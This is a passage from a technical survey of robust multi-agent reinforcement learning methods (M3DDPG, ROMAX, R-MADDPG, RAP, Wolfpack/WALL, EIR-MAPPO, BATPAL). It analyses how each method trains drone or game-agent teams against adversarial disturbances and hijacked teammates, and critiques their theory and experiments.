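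Taken literally, the objective is far too pessimistic for a team. In the load-lifting game without wind, two drones earn 10 if both go north, 4 if both go south and 0 if they split up. If the other drone may do anything, going north and going south each guarantee 0, so the objective ranks them equally. A drone that can randomise gets its best guarantee, about 2.9, by going north with probability 2/7. Two drones that did this would earn about 2.9 on average instead of 10. Cooperation requires some limit on how far teammates can stray, which the formula lacks but the algorithm introduces through the way it approximates the minimum.

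### One gradient step in place of a search

With continuous actions and a neural network as critic, nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly. Searching for it by repeated gradient descent at every update would take too long. Li and colleagues instead treat the critic as a straight slope near the other agents' current actions and take a single step downhill:

$$\hat\epsilon_j=-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_{M,i}(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\qquad\text{for every } j\neq i.$$

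A round of training starts as in MADDPG, with a batch of past steps and every agent's next action. For each agent $i$, the training code then does the following:

1. It shifts the next actions of all agents except $i$ by one downhill step, $\hat\epsilon'_j$.
2. It fits the critic to the target $y=r_i+\gamma\,Q'_{M,i}(x',a'_i,a'_{-i}+\hat\epsilon'_{-i})$, where $Q'_{M,i}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.
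3. It shifts the other agents' stored actions in the same way and adjusts the actor along

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\ \nabla_{a_i}Q_{M,i}(x,a_i,a_{-i}+\hat\epsilon_{-i})\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

The actor thus learns the action that would be best if the other agents changed their actions slightly to its disadvantage. This requires one more gradient computation.

The hostile moves occur only inside these calculations. In the simulator, all agents follow their own policies with some exploration noise. The buffer therefore holds no actions that a teammate chose in order to do harm, and the critic has to extrapolate to such actions from ordinary play.

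The number $\alpha$ sets both the length of the search step and how far the other agents may deviate. At $\alpha=0$ the algorithm is MADDPG. According to Li and colleagues, a small $\alpha$ keeps the approximation accurate but can leave the policy far from the minimax solution. With a large $\alpha$, the approximation error disrupts learning, and the agents may fail to learn good policies.

A fixed $\alpha$ could also make training very unstable, because gradient sizes change as the critic learns. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each gradient so that the step always has length $\alpha$. This rescaling still failed in some hard environments, possibly because even a short step can overwhelm an action close to zero, so there they make the step proportional to the size of the action. They chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In principle only opponents need the perturbation, but they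 found that adding smaller perturbations to teammates improved the policies further.

A one-dimensional example shows how the single step can mislead. Suppose the critic's estimate depends on another agent's action $a$, between −1.5 and 1.5, as

$$Q(a)=(a^2-1)^2+0.3a,$$

and that this agent currently plays $a=0.8$. The slope there is −0.852, so the downhill step goes to the right.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Perturbed action | Estimated return $Q$ |
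|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| True minimum | −1.04 | −0.31 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, agent $i$ prepares for a return of 0.31, while the worst possible return is −0.31. More steps of the same size would only lower the estimate to 0.29, in the nearby dip at $a=0.96$, because a hill separates it from the deeper dip on the left. With $\alpha=0.5$, the step overshoots the nearby dip, and the action meant to be hostile raises the estimate from 0.37 to 0.62, so agent $i$ would train against a helpful partner.

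The step works well over a short distance, though. The lowest value of $Q$ among all actions within 0.1 of 0.8 is 0.306, and the single step reaches 0.312. M3DDPG is thus a reasonable approximation to worst-case training against small deviations, but a poor one to its original objective. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it explores only locally worst situations and may perform poorly against drastically different opponents.

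### Four tests against opponents

Li and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG in four of Lowe and colleagues' simulated environments, each with a team and one opponent. The RMA3C tests also used two of these, keep-away and physical deception, although keep-away here has two agents against the opponent. In covert communication, a speaker sends a listener a message in code while an eavesdropper tries to reconstruct it. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two large obstacles.

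Li and colleagues trained both the team and the opponent with M3DDPG and with MADDPG, then played all four pairings on the same 2,500 starting layouts. In every environment, the team scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and the opponent with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped. They plot these scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but do not tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

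In a more demanding test, they froze each trained team, gave the opponent the negative of the team's reward, and trained the opponent from scratch until its performance levelled off. This resembles Littman's test with trained challengers. The M3DDPG teams earned more reward than the MADDPG teams in all four environments. The opponent could choose any action, including deviations much larger than $\alpha$, so the result is some evidence that robustness to small deviations carried over to larger ones.

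However, the changed behaviour in these tests always came from an opponent. None of the tests replaced a teammate or used a fully cooperative task, so they provide little evidence about a drone team with a faulty member.

### Bounding the worst case from below

A search for the minimum returns the value of an action it has tried, and the true minimum may be lower, so the one-step value is an upper bound on the worst case. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) points out that raising an upper bound does not guarantee a better worst case, and replaces it with a lower bound.

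The difficulty comes from the critic's hidden units. Each is a *ReLU*, which outputs its input $z$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a network of such kinks can have many separate dips. Suppose $z$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Sun and colleagues let the unit's output $x$ be anything that satisfies

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

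These conditions describe a triangle that contains the true output. The enlarged set includes every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so the minimum over it can't be above the true minimum. The set is also convex, which removes the separate local minima and turns the search into a linear program. This technique is called *convex relaxation*.

The relaxation makes the lower bound pessimistic. Suppose two units both receive a teammate's action, which lies between −1 and 1, and the critic subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The outputs cancel, so the critic's estimate is always 0. The relaxation lets the two outputs vary separately. When the action is 0, one output can be 0 and the other 0.5, so the lower bound is −0.5.

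In practice Sun and colleagues use a weighted average of two bounds that are cheaper to compute. Both lie below the true minimum, so their average does too. Early in training the gap can be large, and for stability they train the actor on a mixture,

$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i})+\kappa\,\bar Q_i(o,a_i),$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is the lower bound and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. The critic's target contains the same mixture. The computation added only about 8 per cent to the time per training iteration compared with MADDPG.

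Sun and colleagues call the method "certifiably robust". The certificate guarantees that, for a given joint observation and a given action of agent $i$, the critic's output does not fall below $\bar Q_i$ for any actions of the other agents within a fixed distance of their current ones. But the critic is a learned estimate, trained mostly on ordinary play, and nothing limits its error when teammates behave strangely. The certificate therefore gives no lower bound on the return that a real team would earn. Sun and colleagues also write that maximising the bound guarantees a maximum of the original inner objective, but the policy with the highest lower bound need not have the highest true minimum.

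They also describe the result as approximating the *globally* worst situation, but the search covers only a ball of radius at most 0.1. In the one-dimensional example, a ball of that size around 0.8 excludes the deep dip at −1.04. An exact search of the ball would find 0.306, close to the single step's 0.312. The relaxation removes the need to tune a step size, but it doesn't by itself prepare the team for drastically different behaviour.

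Sun and colleagues tested the method on predator-prey and physical deception. They trained five versions of each side with each method and played every pairing for 250 episodes. The table shows each side's average reward per step, summed over opponents from all three methods, with standard errors.

| Method | Three predators | Lone prey | Two deceivers | Lone adversary in deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
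| MADDPG | 0.174 ± 0.080 | −2.361 ± 0.230 | 0.835 ± 0.150 | −2.298 ± 0.061 |
| M3DDPG | 0.514 ± 0.158 | −2.047 ± 0.193 | 0.848 ± 0.139 | −2.400 ± 0.050 |
| ROMAX | 1.120 ± 0.183 | −1.173 ± 0.083 | 0.892 ± 0.033 | −1.697 ± 0.048 |

ROMAX has the highest total in every column. The evidence that it helps a cooperating team is mixed. The predators gained a lot, but the difference between the teams of deceivers is well within the errors, and nearly all of ROMAX's advantage in that environment comes from the lone adversary.

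M3DDPG's combined score in physical deception, −1.552, is slightly below MADDPG's −1.463. Sun and colleagues suggest that M3DDPG's sensitive step size may be the cause and infer that a value tuned on one task doesn't transfer to another. They also trained new predators against a frozen prey, with three training runs. The ROMAX prey kept the highest return, while M3DDPG and MADDPG performed about equally. Li and colleagues instead froze the predators and trained the prey, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs, but it does suggest that M3DDPG's advantage depends on the role and perhaps on careful tuning.

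### A learned nature for each agent

Zhang and colleagues, who brought robust Markov games into multi-agent learning, turn the imaginary player called nature into a neural network. In their algorithm, R-MADDPG, each agent $i$ has its own nature network $\nu_i(s,a)$, which outputs a reward for the current state and joint action. The critic learns from that reward instead of the one the simulator returned:

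$$y=\nu_i(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a').$$

Each update adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate and the nature network to lower its own output. The nature network needs no critic because it changes only the rewards and so does not affect which states the team visits.

The network would lower its output indefinitely without a penalty, so Zhang and colleagues add one, $\eta(\nu_i(s,a)-\bar r_i)^2$, on the output's distance from the reward $\bar r_i$ that the simulator returned. They found that $\eta$ values of 0.001 and 0.01 were too small to keep the output within the uncertainty set, but values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked.

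A short calculation casts doubt on how much this has to do with the worst case. If the network is flexible enough, it can minimise $\nu+\eta(\nu-\bar r_i)^2$ separately for every state and joint action. With both terms averaged over the data, the minimum lies at

$$\nu_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\bar r_i\mid s,a]-\frac{1}{2\eta},$$

which is the average reward minus a constant. At $\eta=0.1$ the constant is 5, and at $\eta=0.001$ it is 500, which fits the finding that small values were too weak. But a constant deduction from every reward doesn't change which policy is best over episodes of fixed length, just as wind that took 2 points off every entry left the load-lifting game unchanged. What remains is a network that has averaged the noise out of the rewards. An ordinary critic also averages noise away, but it learns from less steady targets. Real networks only approximate this minimum, so some worst-case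 pressure may survive.

The tests add random noise to the rewards, at a level set by $\lambda$, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A trained policy doesn't use rewards, so the noise can harm it only during training. The tests therefore measure how well each method learns from unreliable rewards, not how well a team handles problems after deployment.

In cooperative navigation without noise, MADDPG, M3DDPG and R-MADDPG all reached a success rate close to 1. As noise increased, MADDPG and M3DDPG struggled to occupy all three landmarks, while R-MADDPG had much higher success rates. The keep-away results are less clear. For this task, Zhang and colleagues used one agent and one opponent, and counted how many steps per episode the agent occupied the target. The figures below are for a MADDPG opponent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from 25 pairings of trained models.

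| Agent's training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 ± 1.48 | 6.23 ± 2.77 | 3.75 ± 2.29 | 1.37 ± 1.41 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 ± 1.49 | 9.61 ± 2.95 | 4.19 ± 2.24 | 1.47 ± 1.51 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.05 ± 2.56 | 10.15 ± 3.06 | 7.21 ± 2.78 | 5.35 ± 2.64 |

R-MADDPG clearly outperforms both alternatives only at the highest noise level. With accurate rewards, it occupied the target for less than a third as long as the others. It also did better with some noise than with none, which neither a worst-case objective nor noise filtering would explain. Training may have gone wrong in the noise-free case.

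In physical deception, as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 3, the share of episodes in which the two agents reached the target fell from 0.87 to 0.61 for MADDPG and from 0.83 to 0.72 for R-MADDPG, both against MADDPG opponents. At $\lambda=2$, the robust team reached the target more often than the MADDPG team (0.86 versus 0.68), but so did the opponent it was supposed to deceive (0.66 versus 0.54). In predator-prey without noise, R-MADDPG predators touched a MADDPG prey 3.40 times per episode, compared with 2.31 for MADDPG predators. Zhang and colleagues call this result surprising and conjecture that without noise the nature network fits the true reward closely, so the two methods train in much the same way. Their conjecture agrees with the calculation above.

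The theory behind R-MADDPG also allows nature to change the transitions, and Zhang and colleagues derive the gradient for this case but leave it out of their experiments. Their work was prompted by the gap between simulated and real car racing, which comes largely from differences in dynamics, so they did not test the version of the method most relevant to that problem.

### Why two gradient learners can circle each other

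In other methods, such as RARL and RMA3C, the adversary is a network, and it and the policy adapt to each other during training. Because the two have opposed objectives, training may never converge, whereas a single learner using gradient descent normally converges to a local minimum.

Suppose a drone chooses a correction $x$, an adversary chooses a wind $y$, and the drone loses $xy$ points. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, then

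$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\alpha x.$$

When the wind is positive, the drone lowers its correction. Once the correction is negative, the adversary lowers the wind until it reverses, and the drone then raises its correction. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the pair is 64 per cent further from the equilibrium after 100 steps than at the start.

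A known remedy is the *extra-gradient* method, in which both learners take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply them from the original point. The factor becomes $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$, and after 100 steps the distance has shrunk by 39 per cent.

The remedy doesn't work in general. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, construct problems only slightly different from $xy$ in which a broad family of gradient methods, including extra-gradient, ends up on a cycle that contains no equilibrium. This happens even if the learners take turns, whatever fixed number of steps each one takes. In another example, a good solution exists, but noise in the gradients drives the learners away from it. These two-variable examples prove that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often they happen when real teams train.

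*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that gradient learning can converge to points that are not Nash equilibria and avoid some that are, even in a class of games where it always ends in a cycle or at a fixed point. In worst-case training, then, the fact that an adversary has stopped improving does not prove that the policy has faced its worst disturbance. In the one-dimensional example, an adversary that started at 0.8 would settle at 0.96 and never reach −1.04.

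M3DDPG and ROMAX partly avoid the problem of agents and a trained adversary continually adapting to each other, because they recompute the hostile actions at each update instead of training an adversary. In R-MADDPG, the penalty largely determines the nature network's best output, regardless of the agents' actions. All three methods still train several agents at once, and those agents' gradients can conflict.

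Researchers are still looking for a reliable way to stabilize minimax training. *UACER* (2025) attributes instability in RARL-style training to both policies changing at once, and trains several critics in parallel to steady the estimates. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) reports that gradient descent ascent often fails to reach a stable equilibrium with deep networks, and applies control theory to the training process.

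### Dividing the damage by the size of the disturbance

An adversary can also become too strong. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, argue that adversaries in RARL often learn faster than the policy they attack, and that overly large disturbances then dominate training. Their single-agent method, MMDDPG, makes large disturbances unattractive to the adversary. Let $J_1$ be the discounted cost of the task, which the policy tries to keep low, and let $J_2$ be the discounted sum of the squared disturbances $w_k$. The objective is

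$$\min_\pi\ \max_\mu\ \frac{J_1}{J_2},\qquad J_2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the adversary's policy. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into $\ln J_1-\ln J_2$, which is easier to differentiate. The adversary then gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises by a greater percentage than the squared disturbance does.

The idea comes from $H_\infty$ control, which limits how much a system amplifies disturbances by bounding the ratio of its output to the disturbance that caused it. But a robot arm that has to reach a target has a positive cost even with no disturbance, so the ratio can grow as the disturbance shrinks. Suppose the cost is 24 when $J_2=4$, 12 when $J_2=1$ and 8.1 when $J_2=0.01$. The ratios are 6, 12 and 810, so the adversary does best by doing almost nothing. Lee and Lee suggest adding a constant to the cost where it isn't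 positive, and say that this preserves the solution. With a ratio, adding a constant generally changes the solution and favors tiny disturbances even more. Exploration noise and a small constant in the denominator keep the adversary in their program from vanishing altogether, but some of the stability may come from the adversary being weak.

Lee and Lee tested MMDDPG on two simulated robot arms, one reaching for a target and the other pushing an object, with ten training runs per method. They tested both arms under random forces and, separately, under changes in joint damping and gearing. On the reaching task with random forces, MMDDPG and RARL performed similarly well. On the harder pushing task, MMDDPG had the lowest average cost and the least variation between runs, while RARL's performance became erratic. Lee and Lee present these results only as plots. MMDDPG also did better than ordinary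 training without an adversary, so the adversary's disturbances had some use. They don't compare MMDDPG with training under mild random forces, which would show whether the adversary needs to learn.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the adversary in another way. Training on conditions that no policy can survive, like the storm in the first drone example, does not help the policy improve. The method therefore trains a classifier to recognise conditions that some policy can survive, and concentrates worst-case training on those while still exploring others. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50 per cent more of the challenging starting conditions than policies trained with the best existing method. For a drone team, whether a gust is survivable can depend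 on what the teammates do, so the classifier would also have to account for their policies. Lee and Lee likewise leave extending their method to several agents for future work.

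## Simulation: training against learned adversaries inside the team

M3DDPG and ROMAX alter teammates' actions only inside the critic's calculations. Other methods put a hostile teammate into the simulator. An adversarial policy controls one or more drones for all or part of an episode, and the other drones still have to complete the mission.

### An attacker that learns

Training alternates as in RARL, with one side frozen while the other learns. While the team is frozen, the attacker can treat the other drones as part of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to lower the team's return. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to prove that every fixed team has a most harmful attacker. The objective is still the worst-case one, with the attacker's policy $\hat\pi$ as the perturbation.

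An attacker can learn such an attack with little training. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, cite earlier attacks that beat leading agents after less than 3 per cent of the training steps those agents had needed. They also note that retraining an agent against one attacker can leave it weaker against others.

The methods differ mainly in how much power the attacker gets. It may control one drone or several, for a whole mission or for a few steps. A budget can limit the size of each disturbance, the number of attacked steps or the chance that the attacker's command goes through. Over a 100-step mission, an attacker with a budget of eight steps controls as many steps on average as one with an 8 per cent chance of control at every step. But only the fixed budget lets the attacker choose when to attack, such as when two drones cross paths.

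What the team knows also matters, because drones that know which teammate is hijacked can keep away from it. Without that knowledge, they risk relying on a hijacked drone or avoiding a sound one.

### Several adversaries in place of one

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied single robots, but later work on teams uses its method, RAP, as a baseline. The adversary adds a disturbance, at most a quarter as large as the robot's largest action, to each of the robot's actions.

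They argue that a single adversary can teach the robot to compensate for one particular disturbance. Suppose a drone can't sense the wind and picks a fixed correction $c$. The wind $w$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, and the drone loses $(w+c)^2$ points. Against an adversary that always plays $w=1$, the drone learns $c=-1$ and loses nothing. With that correction, it loses 4 points when $w=-1$ and 1 point in still air ($w=0$). If it trains equally against two adversaries, one that always plays $w=1$ and one that always plays $w=-1$, its average loss is $1+c^2$. It therefore learns $c=0$ and never loses more than 1 point.

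RAP trains $n$ adversaries and draws one of them at random for each episode:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\,a_t+\alpha\bar a^{\,i}_t)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the robot's network weights, $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, $\bar a^{\,i}_t$ for that adversary's action, and $\alpha$ for its strength. The robot learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The objective does not reward adversaries for differing from one another, so their variety comes from random starting weights and noisy gradients.

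If the adversaries were perfect, one would be enough for this objective. For a fixed robot policy, each adversary minimises its own term, so $n$ perfect adversaries would all reach the same worst-case return, and the average of their returns would be the same. The benefit of using more than one must come from how imperfect adversaries and the robot learn together. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation, but suggest that a population may approximate an adversary that randomises between strategies.

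In one test they swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against those from other runs, while robots trained with three held up. These attacks were of the kind used in training. A second test, with eight unfamiliar combinations of friction on different body parts, was not. The table shows average rewards for three simulated robots, with ten training runs per method:

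| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The hopper gained most from training against a population of adversaries, but its scores were uneven. With three adversaries, it scored more than 2,000 in five of the eight tests and about 600 in the other three, barely more than without an adversary. Domain randomisation, which varied friction and mass in training, scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. Domain randomisation did badly on the half-cheetah, where Vinitsky and colleagues found that training had favoured the lowest friction values. With a different friction range, it became the most robust method there too.

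### Attackers with a fixed number of moves

Yuan and colleagues brought varied attackers into teams in 2023 with a method called ROMANCE. As *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the attacker sees the state, the joint action that the team has chosen and the number of attacks it has left. It may change the joint action at no more than $K$ steps in an episode. When it strikes, it makes one agent $i$ take the action with that agent's lowest individual score:

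$$\tilde a^i=\arg\min_{a}\ Q^i(\tau^i,a).$$

ROMANCE generates many such attackers by an evolutionary procedure. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one part of the attackers' training loss lowers the team's return and another rewards differences between attackers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. RAP does not explicitly reward such differences.

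As in Han and colleagues' model, a fixed attacker leaves the team with an ordinary Dec-POMDP, and Yuan and colleagues use this to claim convergence to an optimal policy. The guarantee covers only one attacker that never changes, but ROMANCE keeps generating new ones. The guarantee also doesn't make a Dec-POMDP easier to solve.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six StarCraft battles. It won 87.5 per cent of games against evolved attackers, compared with 69.6 per cent for ordinary QMIX. These attackers were new but came from the same procedure as the training attackers, so the result measures robustness to the kind of attack used in training.

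### Attacking the agents that come to help

When an attack hits only one agent at a time, the others can learn to cover for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' Wolfpack attack therefore goes after the helpers:

1. It picks one agent at random and forces the action that lowers the team score $Q_{\text{tot}}$ most.
2. It estimates who would respond. The program takes one gradient step that adjusts the other agents' individual scores to make up for the drop in the team score. It then ranks those agents by how much their action probabilities would change.
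3. For the next three steps, it forces harmful actions on the $m$ agents at the top of that ranking.

The attack happens once or twice per episode, and a second network, a transformer, chooses when. It learns from stored episodes to predict the next states, and the program uses these predictions to estimate how much an attack starting at each of the next 20 steps would lower the team score. The lower the *temperature* $T$, the more likely the attacker is to choose the most damaging moment. If an attack now would lower the score by 2 points and an attack at any of the other 19 steps would lower it by 1, the attacker strikes now with probability 0.999 at $T=0.1$, 0.28 at $T=0.5$ and 0.055 at $T=10$.

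The defence, WALL, trains a team under this attack for 3 million steps, starting from a QMIX policy with 1 million steps of ordinary training. The table gives average win rates over the six battles and five training runs:

| Training | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

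The Wolfpack attackers in these tests came from separate training runs but were trained by the same method as those used to train WALL. The random and evolved attackers are different types, so WALL's gains against them are evidence that its robustness carried over. But all three types force agents to take wrong actions, and the table includes no tests with faulty sensors or changed dynamics.

The budget also favours the Wolfpack attack, because it counts attacked steps rather than attacked agents. With $m=3$, one attack forces up to ten wrong actions in four steps, while a single-agent attacker forces four. The extra attacked agents probably do not explain all of the attack's strength, though. In the battle with three marines, Lee, Hwang and colleagues' cap on $m$ allows at most one follow-up agent, yet the attack cut QMIX's win rate from 99.2 to 31.0 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent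 under evolved attackers.

In their further experiments, the most harmful attack was not always the best one to train against. Teams became more robust when the attacker chose its first victim at random than when it chose the agent whose loss would hurt most. A very low temperature made teams less robust because the attacks kept hitting the same moments. In the battle with eight marines, $m=3$ worked best, and $m=4$ disrupted learning. The settings that worked better all depart from a strict minimax objective, either to vary the attacks or to give the team an opponent it can learn from.

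Lee, Hwang and colleagues take their convergence guarantee from Yuan and colleagues. That guarantee assumes a fixed attacker, but the Wolfpack attacker computes its moves from $Q_{\text{tot}}$, which changes throughout WALL's training.

### Working out who is compromised

Li, Guo and colleagues developed EIR-MAPPO, an extension of MAPPO in which the team estimates which member is adversarial. At the start of each episode, the program assigns every agent a hidden type, 0 for sound and 1 for compromised. All agents are sound in half the training episodes. In the rest, one agent follows the attacker's policy throughout and can take any action available to it.

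A game in which players don't know one another's types is a *Bayesian game*. A team could choose the policy that is best on average over the types it expects before the episode begins, which game theorists call an *ex ante* solution. EIR-MAPPO aims for an *ex interim* solution, in which each agent updates its belief about the types $\theta$ from its history $H$:

$$\pi_*(\cdot\mid H)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

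The load-lifting game without wind shows how the belief changes a drone's best choice. Two drones earn 10 if both go north, 4 if both go south and 0 if they split up. Suppose a sound partner always goes north, while a hijacked one does whatever hurts most. Drone 1 should always go north if it puts the chance of a hijacking below 5/7. Above that, it should go north with probability 2/7, which is also the best mix under M3DDPG's literal objective.

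If each drone is hijacked in a quarter of episodes, a sound drone 1 starts with a belief of 1/3 that its partner is hijacked. An *ex ante* policy never revises this belief, so it always goes north and earns 10 with a sound partner and 0 with a hijacked one. An agent that updates its belief can switch after seeing its partner go south often enough.

During training, the simulator knows the true types, and the program uses them as labels to train a *belief network*, a recurrent network that estimates which agents are compromised from an agent's past observations. Each actor receives this estimate as an extra input. The attacker updates at every iteration and the team only at every fifth or tenth, so the team faces an attacker that has had time to adapt. Li, Guo and colleagues preferred this to giving the attacker a much higher learning rate, which made training unstable.

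They prove that an *ex interim* equilibrium exists in finite games and that, as time goes to infinity, it does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst attacker. The second theorem is of little help in a short mission. At $\gamma=0.95$, their setting for StarCraft, a point earned after 200 steps counts for about 0.00004 of a point today. The belief can also become accurate only if a hijacked drone behaves differently from a sound one, so an attacker that cooperates until the decisive moment gives the others no warning.

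The algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium with probability 1, but the proof assumes, among other things, that a globally stable equilibrium exists and that every state and action is visited infinitely often.

The experiments use three environments: Han and colleagues' two-state game, played for 100 steps; a foraging task in which agents can only collect food together; and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, with one of the four hijacked. Li, Guo and colleagues froze each finished team and trained a new attacker against each of its members in turn, as Littman did with his challengers. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments, and matched a version that knew the true types. Without an attack, it performed about as well as MAPPO.

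The StarCraft recordings suggest how EIR-MAPPO succeeded. MADDPG agents followed a hijacked marine away from the battle, leaving one teammate to face three enemies. Agents trained with the *ex ante* version of EIR-MAPPO sometimes retreated because they mistook the attacker for an ally coming to help. EIR-MAPPO's agents concentrated their fire and moved healthy marines forward to protect wounded ones.

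Li, Guo and colleagues also tested the team against disturbances it had not trained with: an agent that acts at random, false observations, and attackers trained against a different algorithm. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.8 per cent in the two-state game, 5.9 per cent in foraging and 25.5 per cent in StarCraft.

They explain the result for false observations by noting that such observations affect the team only through the actions they cause. This explanation holds here because the noise affected one agent at a time. To its teammates, an agent misled by its sensors is the same as any other agent that acts strangely, and training had already covered every possible action by one agent. If fog confused all the cameras at once, several agents would act wrongly together, which is outside the uncertainty set.

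### Partial control

An attacker might control an agent only intermittently. Liu and colleagues model this with two agents, one that the attacker partly controls and another that has to cope with it. (They call the second agent the victim, but this section uses that word for the controlled agent.) At each step, the attacker's policy chooses the controlled agent's action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent's normal policy does. Li, Mao and colleagues use the same mixture to disturb actions.

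If rewards lie between 0 and 1, partial control changes the other agent's expected return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is loose, like the similar bounds for false observations. At $\gamma=0.95$, it exceeds the highest possible return, 20, once $\epsilon$ is above 0.025.

Liu and colleagues also show that a small $\epsilon$ makes the attack harder to detect, because it limits how much the attack can change which states the agents visit. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted share of time spent in any group of states changes by at most 0.19. This matters for methods like EIR-MAPPO, which must detect an attack from behaviour. The attacks that are hardest to detect can also do the least expected damage.

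To train a robust defender, Liu and colleagues let the attacker learn much faster than the defender. The attacker then stays close to its best reply, so each update to the defender approximately improves its worst-case return. They prove that this procedure reaches the most robust policy overall in a polynomial number of steps. This is a stronger claim than EIR-MAPPO's, but it applies to a setting with two agents that both see the full state.

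They tested the defence on a small poker game and on Robosumo, in which two simulated robots wrestle. Training was more stable than with self-play or with an attacker that learned at the same speed, and the finished policies were less exploitable. *Exploitability* here measures the return under the most harmful attacker with the same budget, so the tests cover only the kind of attack used in training. Both games are contests, so applying the results to a drone team would require evidence from tasks that require cooperation.

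### Attackers that don't do their worst

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) argue that teams trained only against a worst-case attacker may respond badly to behaviour that isn't worst-case. A broken motor controller, for example, doesn't try to minimise the team's return, and a thief who wants one drone may not care about the others. Kazari and Dán also argue that gradient methods may not find the worst attacker, and that a team can overfit to the one it trains against.

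Their method, BATPAL, sorts attackers by the damage they do to an ordinary cooperative team. If that team earns $V_{\max}$ when left alone, $V_{\min}$ under the worst attack on a given agent, and $V$ under the attack in question, the *severity* is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

BATPAL takes an attacker's effect on the ordinary team, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides that scale into $K$ equal bands. For each band, it trains an attacker to harm the current team as much as possible, with a penalty that keeps the attacker's effect on the ordinary team within the band. The current team learns to estimate which agent is the attacker and which band the attacker belongs to. Kazari and Dán prove that attackers with very different effects on the ordinary team must also behave differently, so the bands provide a measurable way to vary the attackers' behavior.

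They also bound *regret*, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return against the same attacker. A policy trained for band $k$ has regret of at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ against any attacker in that band. With five bands ($K=5$), the policy for the mildest band ($k=1$) has regret of at most a fifth of $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$.

But the ordinary team satisfies the same bound without any robust training. By the definition of severity, an attack in band $k$ lowers the ordinary team's return by at most that amount, and no policy could earn more than $V_{\max}$. The bound therefore can't show that training in bands helps, and the case for BATPAL depends on experiments. Kazari and Dán report that BATPAL's teams adapt better than teams trained with earlier robust methods to attackers not seen in training.

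## Cross-tests: trained teams against adversaries they have not met

A team that trains against an attacker may learn to cope with hijacked teammates in general, or only with the habits of that attacker. A cross-test helps tell these apart by pitting the team against an attacker that trained against a different team. Kazari and Dán did this with ten attackers and five kinds of team, including their own BATPAL.

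### How BATPAL keeps its attackers apart

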